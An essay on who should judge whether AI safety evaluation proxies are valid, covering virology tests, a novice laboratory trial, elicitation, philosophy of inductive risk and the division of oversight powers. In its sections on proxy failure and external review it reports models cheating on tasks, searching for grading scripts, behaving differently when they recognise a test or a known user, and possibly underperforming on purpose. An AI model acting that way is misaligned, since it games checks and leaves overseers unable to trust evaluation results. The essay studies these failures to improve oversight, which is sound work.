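# Who should decide whether a safety evaluation proxy is valid: developers, regulators and independent auditors

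## Safety evaluation proxies and what it means for one to be valid

A safety evaluation proxy is a measurable result, such as a test score or a survey answer, that people use in place of a danger or safeguard they cannot measure directly. Proxies are especially important for large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and governments want to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, but they cannot safely find out by giving it to a would-be attacker. Evaluators instead test the model on, for example, practical virology and infer the danger from its score.

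People often set a threshold in advance, which is the score on a proxy at which a safeguard, a delay or a ban takes effect. For instance, a company might promise to block certain biology questions once a model outscores the average virologist. Where to set the threshold depends partly on how much risk is tolerable, which is a value judgment, and partly on what the score means.

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated conclusion drawn from a proxy for a stated use. Validation is the work of gathering and weighing that evidence. A proxy's context of use is the decision, type of system and conditions for which people accept it. A virology score that is good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely may be far from adequate for deciding that a model needs no safeguards.

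The main candidates for deciding whether a proxy is valid are developers, regulators and independent auditors. The developer is the company that builds the model, so it knows the model best and has the most at stake in the decision. A regulator is a public body with legal power to set requirements, demand evidence or restrict a model. An independent auditor is a body that checks a developer's tests or claims and works outside the developer's control.

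### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Any of these judges can assess whether a test supports a particular conclusion but, strictly speaking, not whether the test itself is valid. "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences," the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies that idea to AI. Suppose a model solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is decent evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, because the two draw on overlapping techniques, but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert, since human reasoning includes common sense and much else that the Olympiad leaves out. The further a conclusion goes beyond what the evaluator measured, the more evidence it needs. Some measurement theorists reject this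 view of validity, as Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge, but professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), by four of the same researchers, reduces the approach to three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what did someone test, and do the two match?

The framework separates five kinds of validity, and its worked examples come mostly from mathematics and science. Each has a counterpart in safety testing.

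Content validity concerns whether an evaluation covers all the relevant cases. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) poses problems in laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and many of its questions include an image. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model Beam, gives results for just the 107 text-only questions out of 279 and warns readers against treating the score as performance on the whole test. This warning is a small piece of validation, because without it a reader might draw a conclusion about troubleshooting in general from questions that don't require the model to interpret images.

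A result has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome, or agrees with a standard, that people already have reason to trust. For a virology exam, the obvious outcome is what happens when people use the model in a laboratory, which a trial described below tried to find out.

An evaluation has construct validity if it measures the abstract quality it is meant to measure, such as honesty, and little else. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick study that its author calls very tentative, tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after one line was added stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the same line, the earlier Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only from 57% to 53%. A low cheating rate on a test like this could come from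 honesty or from skill at recognising tests, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

External validity means that a result holds in other settings. The AI Security Institute, a British government testing body known as UK AISI, studied whether models admit to being an AI when a user asks. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. UK AISI also found that real people's phrasing varied far more than that of machine-written test questions, and that only 31% of people asked directly in ambiguous situations. An evaluator who used a narrow set of synthetic questions could therefore rank the models carefully and still give a misleading picture of how they behave with the public.

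The last kind is consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people act on the result. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and a model in the higher class brings its developer many more obligations. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that if the benchmarks fail to track the risk, the classification may become meaningless and give people a false sense of security. They also list gaming as a hazard, since people have a reason to target the score itself once it has consequences.

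Under the framework, an evaluator does not always need to establish all five kinds of validity. Content and external validity always need support. Criterion validity matters most when the conclusion concerns another outcome that can be measured directly, and construct validity matters most when it concerns an abstract quality. Safety testing is hard to fit into this scheme because the outcome of greatest interest is often one that nobody may ethically produce. No review board would approve a trial in which amateurs try to make a dangerous pathogen. Evaluators therefore need a test that is closer to the dangerous task than an exam is but still safe to run.

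### A virology score and a laboratory trial

The VCT is a good example because researchers have tried to do this. Its makers developed it with 57 expert virologists, and it had 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work when it appeared in 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own declared areas. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6%, according to OODA Loop's *AI outsmarts virus experts in the lab raising biohazard fears*, which summarizes a Time report. Seth Donoughe, one of the test's makers, told Time that the results made him a "little nervous" because virtually anyone now had access to an AI virology expert.

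The worry is that a person with no training could use the model to do some of what an expert does in the lab. This is an inference from the model's score, which shows that it answers experts' questions better than experts do.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the second proposition. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no protocols, and no human guidance beyond safety training. They had five tasks: accurate pipetting, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA.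 The middle three represent the essential steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the main outcome was completing all three. The researchers chose the AI models, which included o3 and the Gemini 2.5 series, partly for their VCT scores. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but the difference just missed statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider and statistically significant. AI users also got further through the procedures and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the data after the fact and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success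 on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

They offer two explanations for the gap between exam results and laboratory results. The first is that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language and can often tell when an answer is wrong. In the DNA assembly task, models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and the AI group requested the correct materials no more often than the others. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to watch than to read about. The second explanation is that participants never got the best answers the models could give. Heavier use of the AI did not predict success at growing cells, which is evidence against a simple version of this explanation.

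The trial gives little support for the step from "outscores virologists" to "turns novices into virologists", but it does not justify much stronger conclusions. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly the effect the researchers had planned for. The pooled estimate for that sequence still leaves room for a doubling. Everyone in the AI group also had access to the same leading models, so the trial could not show whether VCT scores predict laboratory help, as criterion validity would require. Testing that would require comparing weaker and stronger models to see whether the help rises with the score. The trial did not study people with training, who can judge a model's answers and might gain much more. Its models also date from mid-2025 and are old for this field, and Hong and colleagues caution against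 using the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

The trial is also a proxy, because participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of as one project, and the researchers simplified some of the tasks. It is a much closer proxy for the danger than a multiple-choice exam, but the inference from "no significant difference" to "no danger" needs its own validation.

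### What makes a low score reassuring

The virology trial concerned whether a high score should cause alarm. Developers rely at least as heavily on the opposite inference, that a model with a poor score is safe. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for each, and try to get the model to perform them. If it succeeds, they hold it back, and if it fails, they treat it as unlikely to be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want developers to state and justify the assumptions behind this reasoning.

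It assumes that the threat modelling is complete. The evaluators must have thought of every route to harm that an attacker or the model itself might find, because they will not test any route they have overlooked.

Barnett and Thiergart define proxy task validity strictly, requiring that a model that fails the proxy task be unable to do the dangerous one. The trial by Hong and colleagues does not test this. It suggests that a high VCT score is not sufficient for turning novices into competent virologists, but a low score could still be decent evidence that a model is safe. Separate evidence would be needed to show whether a model could do badly on the VCT and still give an attacker decisive help in some unexpected way.

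The remaining assumption is adequate elicitation. Evaluators elicit an ability by drawing it out of the model with better instructions, extra tools or further training, and they must do this well enough that a failure reflects the model rather than their own lack of effort.

How plausible these assumptions are depends on the threat. When the concern is misuse by people, evaluators need to understand the threat as well as the attackers do and get at least as much out of the model. That is hard, particularly against a hostile state, but evaluators can gain an advantage by, for example, testing a version without safety training that the public never sees. When the concern is a model acting on its own, matching human attackers is no longer enough. The model might find ways to cause harm that people miss, or reach a goal without using the skills being tested, and Barnett and Thiergart do not see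 how anyone could currently justify the assumptions. They are even more pessimistic about using current tests to forecast the abilities of future models. Such forecasts require milder warning abilities to appear long enough before the dangerous ones for someone to notice, and no existing method can establish that they will.

### How proxies fail

The companion paper *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives a 2024 example of poor elicitation. On a cybersecurity benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common class of software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies a model with tools and steps to follow. Without any retraining, it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. Taking the 5%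 as a measure of the model's danger would have understated it by a factor of at least fourteen. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a minimum, because a model that does something in a test can certainly do it, but a model that fails may still succeed with better elicitation.

A test can also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that it can no longer rule out a dangerous ability. If passing does not prove danger either, a test that every new model passes provides no information about whether a model is dangerous. The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows a possible early sign of saturation. Beam came first on one of the report's biology tests, but only one percentage point separated the top five models. Such close scores do not prove saturation, since models can also cluster at a mediocre score, but they make the test a poor way to tell the leading models apart.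 Salaudeen and colleagues note that when all the scores are similar, it is difficult to detect whether they predict anything.

Whether a test is saturated also depends on the conclusion it is used to support. o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, which left plenty of room for later models to improve, so the test could still rank them. But the virologists averaged 22.1%, so the VCT was already of no use in 2025 for showing that a model knew less practical virology than a specialist.

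Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may change the behaviour that the test is supposed to sample. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has described models that search for the grading script in the middle of a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) also reports that removing a model's awareness of the evaluation made covert harmful behaviour more common, and that adding awareness made it less common. Anthropic tracks evaluation awareness by inspecting its models' internal states. In 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The company gives little indication of which way the behaviour changed or by how much, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic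 should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Readers therefore cannot correct the alignment results for any resulting error.

*User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, measures a related effect, in which the model responds to who is asking. They worked with Transluce, an independent nonprofit laboratory, and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which places a logged-in user's email address where the model can read it. They created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary members of the public. They gave the model the same items under every identity, about a hundred for each of four tasks. The model had to predict its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimate its chance of solving a hard problem, grade an assistant's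 answer, and respond to borderline harmful requests. The user's identity was irrelevant to all four tasks.

The average shifts were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known AI figure rather than an ordinary user, Claude's confidence that it would act as it had said fell by 1.4 percentage points, its estimated chance of solving a problem fell by 1.5 points, and its grades dropped by 0.11 on a ten-point scale. Invented employees of the same organisations produced weaker shifts in the same direction. The effects were much bigger for particular people. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points, and on borderline requests the model showed suspicion 7.3 points less often and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. With Emily Bender, it showed suspicion 14 points more often. Average rates of outright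 refusal hardly differed between the famous AI group and ordinary users.

Zhong and colleagues then repeated the comparison for Askell on 24 models from six families, including ones from OpenAI and Google. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The ranking of individuals carries over less well. In a full run on the Chinese model GLM-5.2, Askell came 45th and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, came first.

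This is hard to police because it seldom appears in the models' written reasoning. In the main experiment, that reasoning referred to a recognised user in 0.84% of trials and to a possible evaluation in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user more often. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of its reasoning traces, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told the journalist Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field does not really know how to solve the problem. In the same article, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, suggested that evaluators sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being watched. Steinhardt was unconvinced because such sampling does not let anyone anticipate new problems.

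Zhong and colleagues' study is limited to tendencies on fixed prompts and did not measure performance on critical tasks. In pilot runs, they found no effect on several more clear-cut tasks, such as judging whether a transcript showed a model gaming its reward. A multiple-choice score like the VCT's may therefore be fairly safe from this distortion. Tests of caution, or of willingness to help with something dubious, look more vulnerable, so the record of how they were run should include the name and employer in the tester's email address.

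## Whether validity is a matter of fact or of values

Evaluators can find out by experiment whether better scaffolding raises a score, or whether a model cheats less when it recognises a test. But experiments can't make a conclusion about safety certain, so someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to act on. Philosophers of science have argued since the late 1940s over whether that decision can be purely scientific. If it depends partly on values, expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to make it for other people.

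### The argument from inductive risk

Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. The philosopher Carl Hempel introduced the term in 1965, but the classic statement of the argument is older and comes from Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It has four steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept and reject hypotheses.
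2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong.
4. How bad a mistake would be is an ethical question.

Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of doing science. Rudner thought this a much better argument than the usual ones, that scientists choose their topics and have human biases, because opponents could dismiss such choices and biases as outside scientific method. His example is that people want far more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

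Statistical tests involve the same choice. A researcher who uses the common 5% significance level accepts about a one-in-twenty chance of finding an effect when there is none. A stricter level produces fewer of these false positives but, with the same data, makes the researcher more likely to miss a real effect. Rudner quotes the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who wrote that which error is more important to avoid "is a subjective matter".

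The argument depends mostly on its third step, which is easy to read too much into. Values help determine how much evidence to demand, but they are not evidence. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, calls this an indirect role and insists that wanting something to be true is no reason to believe it. The argument matters little where uncertainty is negligible or where a mistake would have no effect outside the field, as Douglas supposes of research on the coherence of atom beams. Neither exception applies to the question of whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon.

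### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. Suppose tests on a batch of polio vaccine make it very probable that the batch contains no active virus. A physician wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The probability may be high enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a scientist who accepts or rejects the batch will be wrong for one of them. Applying the stricter standard to both doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should give both the probability and let them decide.

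Another of Jeffrey's examples shows how the division of labour works. A person thinks it four times as likely as not that the ice on a lake will hold, and considers a dunking exactly as bad as an afternoon's skating is good. Weighting each outcome by its likelihood gives 4 for skating and −1 for the dunking, a total of +3, so it is rational to skate. For someone who agrees about the ice but considers a dunking ten times as bad, the total is 4 − 10 = −6, so it is rational to stay on the shore. In the same way, an evaluator could report a 3% chance that a model would give a novice decisive help with making a virus, and leave others to decide whether 3% is too much.

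Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 3% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 3%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for the view. His answer seems right about belief, since a person can be 80% confident of something without first accepting a hypothesis about their own confidence. It is less convincing about advice. An adviser has to decide when to stop checking and what to write down, and if the only options are "low", "medium" and "high", they must choose which way to err in a borderline case. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics have found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments,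 partly because of how they must communicate their results.

It is also doubtful that evaluators can supply the probabilities. To be 95% confident that a model fails dangerously no more than once in 100,000 conversations, an evaluator would need roughly 300,000 randomly chosen conversations without a failure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that no benchmark of feasible size is enough for sufficiently rare failures, and that evaluators must rely on other evidence. The paper offers no formal method for combining the limits of different kinds of evidence, such as expert opinion and trials with human participants. Any single figure for a model's danger will therefore depend a good deal on judgement.

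Douglas's answer to Jeffrey is the most damaging, because it concerns choices that scientists make before there is any probability to report. Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and looked for liver tumours in the females, with about 50 animals at each dose. Pathologists examined the same slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 reading could not agree, even with a new classification system meant to make things clearer, so they voted and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus.

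A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless will raise few false alarms but miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer and leads to looser regulation. Treating every borderline growth as cancer has the opposite effects. Hiding the doses from the pathologists normally helps, because any leaning toward one diagnosis then affects all the groups alike. It could not fully work in this study because the two higher doses also caused visible liver damage, and most of the borderline cases were in those groups.

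Regulators then needed to know whether dioxin has a safe dose. Finding no detectable effect at the lowest dose was compatible with either answer, because a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an extra cancer in one animal in a hundred. Countries that assumed a safe dose exists set acceptable levels about 100 times higher than countries that did not, such as the United States. An official who received only a final risk estimate could not have seen how much of it came from such assumptions.

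Douglas claims that the pathologists could foresee the consequences of leaning one way or the other and so had a responsibility to consider them. She does not show that any of them let their values affect a reading. Her claim still weakens Jeffrey's division of labour, because even if scientists leave the final decision to others, the probability they report already reflects earlier decisions about which errors to risk.

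### Whether a test's consequences bear on its validity

Specialists in educational and psychological testing have had a similar dispute about what "validity" means. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick argued that "validity judgments are value judgments" and that validity covers the consequences of using a test as well as the evidence about what its scores mean. On this view, values are always part of a score's meaning, and the only choice is whether to examine them openly.

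Messick called for a single judgement that combines what test scores mean with the consequences of using them. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this combines two separate questions: what the scores mean, and whether anyone should use them for a given purpose. Evidence that a biology exam matches the biology curriculum helps answer the first question, but it does not establish that schools should deny a diploma to pupils who fail. Evidence that the exam makes pupils drop out, in turn, has no bearing on whether it measures biology. Cizek borrows an example from William Mehrens, another testing specialist. Whether a raised PSA reading accurately indicates prostate cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows helps the patient. Cizek also maintains that nobody has ever produced the combined judgement Messick wanted.

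Messick and Cizek are closer than this suggests. Messick thought a harmful result reduces a test's validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, such as leaving out something relevant or including something irrelevant. He saw harm that follows from an accurate measurement as a problem of social policy. Cizek accepts that consequences occasionally expose a flaw, and describes an experiment in which men packed golf balls more slowly than women. The assembly line was so close to the workers that people with longer arms were cramped, so the packing speeds partly reflected arm length.

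The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose a regulator blocks a model because of its score on a hacking test, and hospitals lose a tool that would have found faults in their software. That loss is a downside of the policy if the model was dangerous, but a reason to doubt the inference from the score if the test measured ordinary debugging skill rather than the ability to attack computers.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about vocabulary, but it affects who should decide. In Cizek's terms, a government could let experts judge validity and decide on use itself. Experts who rule on validity in Messick's sense also rule on values, even if no one intended them to. Messick had earlier drawn a distinction much like Cizek's in *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (1979), where he judged a test's adequacy as a measure on scientific evidence and the appropriateness of its use on ethical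 grounds.

Cizek's distinction is worth keeping, but neither of its two questions is free of values. Cizek acknowledges that values affect which evidence researchers look for and how they weigh it. Rudner's argument also applies equally to both questions, since even accepting a claim about what a score means requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough.

### Two cut-offs for the same test

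Suppose regulators use one test to screen 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, and can choose between two cut-offs. Cut-off A catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. Cut-off B is stricter. It catches 90% of the dangerous models but clears only 70% of the safe ones.

| | Cut-off A | Cut-off B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught, out of 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Dangerous models missed | 2 | 1 |
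| Safe models cleared, out of 90 | 81 | 63 |
| False alarms | 9 | 27 |

Moving from A to B prevents one miss but adds 18 false alarms, so B is better only if one miss is worse than 18 false alarms. Someone who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm should choose A, and someone who considers it fifty times as bad should choose B. They can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which cut-off is good enough, and further testing of the same models won't settle their disagreement.

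*Fairness On The Ground* (2021) describes a doctor who faces the same arithmetic. The doctor sorts patients into four groups by their risk of cancer and treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. In the lowest-risk group, treating everyone would mean nine unnecessary treatments, while treating nobody would mean one missed cancer, which is as bad as four unnecessary treatments. The doctor should therefore not treat that group and, on the figures given, should treat only the two highest-risk groups. If a missed cancer were ten times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, the doctor should treat all four groups.

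The choice between cut-offs still depends heavily on facts. If the 10 dangerous models were among 1,000 instead of 100, moving from A to B would still prevent one miss but would cause 198 extra false alarms, so even the person with the fifty-to-one ratio should choose A. People also need facts to form a sensible ratio, such as roughly how many people a miss might kill and how long a false alarm would delay a useful product. And if researchers built a test that made fewer errors of both kinds, everyone should prefer it, whatever their ratio. The choice depends on values only when reducing one kind of error means accepting more of the other, which is usually the case once a test exists and the budget is spent.

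Reporting a single overall figure doesn't avoid the choice. Accuracy counts a missed weapon-building model as no worse than a false alarm. On that measure A looks much better than B, because it classifies 89 of the 100 models correctly and B only 72. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) notes that common software packages give the two errors equal weight by default, and that keeping the default is itself a value judgement. Some packages offer a "balanced" setting, which adjusts the weights according to how common each class is. Here it would make one miss equal to nine false alarms because there are nine safe models for every dangerous one, regardless of how much harm either error does.

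### What expertise entitles someone to decide

Expertise gives people technical authority, which means others have reason to believe them about matters they have studied. It does not give them political authority, which is the right to settle a question for people who may still disagree. Evaluators have technical authority over the error rates in the table, and a virologist may know better than anyone how many people a released pathogen would kill. But neither has any special standing to decide how many useful models everyone else should go without to avoid one miss.

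The distinction would matter less if each person could apply their own ratio, as Jeffrey's physician and vet can. But releasing a powerful model is a single decision that exposes everyone to risk, including people who will never use it, so one ratio has to apply to them all. The two errors also affect different people, since a false alarm reduces the developer's sales and deprives users of a product, while a miss could harm anyone.

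Experts have thought about the dangers for longer, which is a good reason to consult them, and a government might reasonably delegate the whole decision to an expert agency. But the agency's right to set the ratio would then come from the government, which can take it back, and not from the agency's knowledge of virology. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) favours deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable, but accepts that this involves "thorny normative trade-offs". It argues, in part, that a limit fixed beforehand makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that whatever risk it finds is tolerable. The paper still recommends that these limits inform decisions rather than determine them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable at present.

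In practice the two kinds of authority are hard to separate, because experts make choices that favour one error over the other long before anyone sees the error rates. One such choice is the comparison group. The Virology Capabilities Test compared models with experts, whereas the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet. The second comparison measures what AI adds, which is often the right thing to measure, but it leaves out any danger the internet already poses. Someone worried about the total danger might want to include that.

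The trial also shows how a balance between errors can arise without the researchers choosing it. Its low statistical power left a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success, while a conventional significance test allows only a 5% chance of a false positive. A reader who took "no significant difference" as reassurance would accept a much greater risk of a missed effect than of a false positive.

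Scoring rules raise the same difficulty. On ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, a model gets five guesses at the label for each picture. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, point out that if the label is "miniature schnauzer", a model scores full marks for guessing that along with "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, and a mailbox and a street sign that may well be in the picture scores nothing. The scoring rule determines which kinds of mistake matter, and someone who sees only the final percentage won't know that. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat the step from a score to a decision as a separate inference with its own conditions, including that the decision rule reflects how good or bad the outcomes are.

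Judging the quality of the evidence requires similar choices. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight worrying properties, such as deception and self-preservation, in models released up to mid-2025. Three of the researchers independently rated each study's validity and settled disagreements by majority vote. They found that the evidence weighed weakly against models having situational awareness, which is knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. Stricter scoring would have changed the verdict to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the line between insufficient evidence and evidence that merely calls for caution is subjective.

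These examples show that experts can't realistically produce pure facts and leave politicians to add the values, but that doesn't give experts the right to decide how to trade one kind of error against another. A surgeon makes dozens of small decisions during an operation that the patient never hears about, but the patient still decides whether to have the operation and which of its main risks to run. Experts running a safety test can similarly identify the technical choices that could change the verdict, as Uuk and colleagues did by trying stricter and more generous scoring. If the verdict on a model stays the same under every reasonable choice of tasks, comparison group and scoring rule, the experts can make those choices themselves. If it changes, they should explain the choice and its likely effect on each kind of error to whoever has political authority over the decision.

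This works only for choices that somebody thinks to vary. Making developers declare their assumptions, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, would reveal more of them, but some will stay hidden because the experts all share them and don't notice they are assumptions. Whoever sets the exchange rate therefore needs technical advisers who did not design the test and are willing to question how it was built.

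## The separate decisions behind a verdict of validity, and who bears the burden of proof

Deciding whether a proxy is valid involves seven powers, and a different body could hold each one. The official who can stop a model's release may not know how to look for flaws in a test, and may depend on an adviser who can find them but has no power over the release. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed, is a useful example.

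| Power | What its holder does | Who could hold it for the VCT |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the harm | Says which danger the proxy should stand for | A legislature worried about amateurs making viruses |
| Proposing the proxy | Offers a measurable result as a stand-in for that danger | The organisation that designed the test |
| Producing validation evidence | Gathers evidence on whether the results support the conclusion | University researchers running a laboratory trial |
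| Challenging or replicating | Looks for flaws, or repeats the work to see whether it holds up | A rival research group |
| Accepting the proxy for a use | Rules that the evidence is good enough for a stated context of use | A regulator |
| Setting the threshold | Chooses the score that triggers a safeguard, delay or ban | A minister, on the regulator's advice |
| Withdrawing acceptance | Ends reliance on the proxy when the evidence no longer supports it | A standing panel of outside scientists |

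Accepting a test and setting its threshold are separate decisions, though they are easy to confuse. The regulator in the table could accept the VCT as a measure of practical virology knowledge and still leave the minister to choose the threshold score. That choice also depends on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

A body can also accept a proxy for one use and refuse it for another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* treats the VCT as a measure of knowledge relevant to risk, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the biological testing of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI, and they distinguish instead between low and high scores. They thought the VCT much more informative than the two other public tests that companies used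 most. But while they would take a poor score on such tests as a good sign that a model adds little risk, they call a high score "highly ambiguous". On that view, a regulator might accept the VCT for clearing models that score poorly but refuse it as proof that a high-scoring model is dangerous.

Developers currently make most of these decisions about their own models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a typical process in which a company's internal teams assess first what a model can do and then its safeguards. Outside assessors can "complement and support" both stages. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the developer picks the categories of risk, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question decides which risks society should tolerate. Letting outsiders run more of the tests would not answer this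 objection, because the developer would still name the harm, set the threshold and accept the evidence.

### Designing a test, running it and judging what it proves

An outside body can design a test, run it and interpret the results while the developer still decides about release, as SecureBio's work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of the model from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The later version scored 52.0% on SecureBio's VCT, higher than every human expert who had taken the test. SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning was still a critical concern.

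In forum notes on third-party risk assessment, Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates fact generation from evidence analysis. Running the VCT generates a fact, the score. Evidence analysis means working out what that fact and many others imply about the risk. Buck counts the dangerous-capability tests run by UK AISI and by METR, an independent evaluator, as fact generation. METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models is evidence analysis.

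Buck finds it odd that well-known papers on AI auditing treat the two as one task, since the two probably take different skills and one organisation need not do both. Buck also suspects that, when the risks are greatest, third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts and companies should report the rest. If so, an independent judge will mostly assess evidence that the developer produced, and the judge's ability to check that evidence will matter more than who ran any particular test.

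The notes also distinguish producers, who make their own assessment, from reviewers, who examine someone else's. A reviewer starts from the developer's choice of harm and proxy, and may never question either. One way to avoid this is to have reviewers argue the opposite case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers did this with Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. DeepMind had argued that its model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals of its own. The reviewers wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argued that DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, that its tests of situational awareness were narrow, and that its tests of stealth overlapped more than their number suggested. Writing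 a counter-case like this uses the power to challenge, but it affects the outcome only if whoever holds the power of acceptance has to answer it.

Secrecy can prevent outsiders from challenging a verdict. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for reports whose conclusions depend on facts they don't state. For example, an auditor might see confidential results and publish only the conclusion that things look fine. This may be the only way to get a company to share the results, but nobody else can then check whether they support the conclusion, so the public has to trust the auditor's judgement as well as its honesty.

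### Two analyses of who should do which part

Two studies from Oxford divide the work of testing among public and private bodies. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, consider who should build the tests, and compare four approaches:

- Government AI safety institutes build tests themselves. They are independent of the companies and can use classified information, but this is expensive and does little to help other test makers grow.
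- Institutes build tests jointly with contractors. This brings in specialists and keeps oversight easy, at the price of extra coordination.
- Institutes or AI companies give grants to third parties. More groups can then replicate results and try experimental methods, with less quality control and less public accountability.
- AI companies build the tests. They have the expertise and can do it cheaply, but they have an interest in favourable results.

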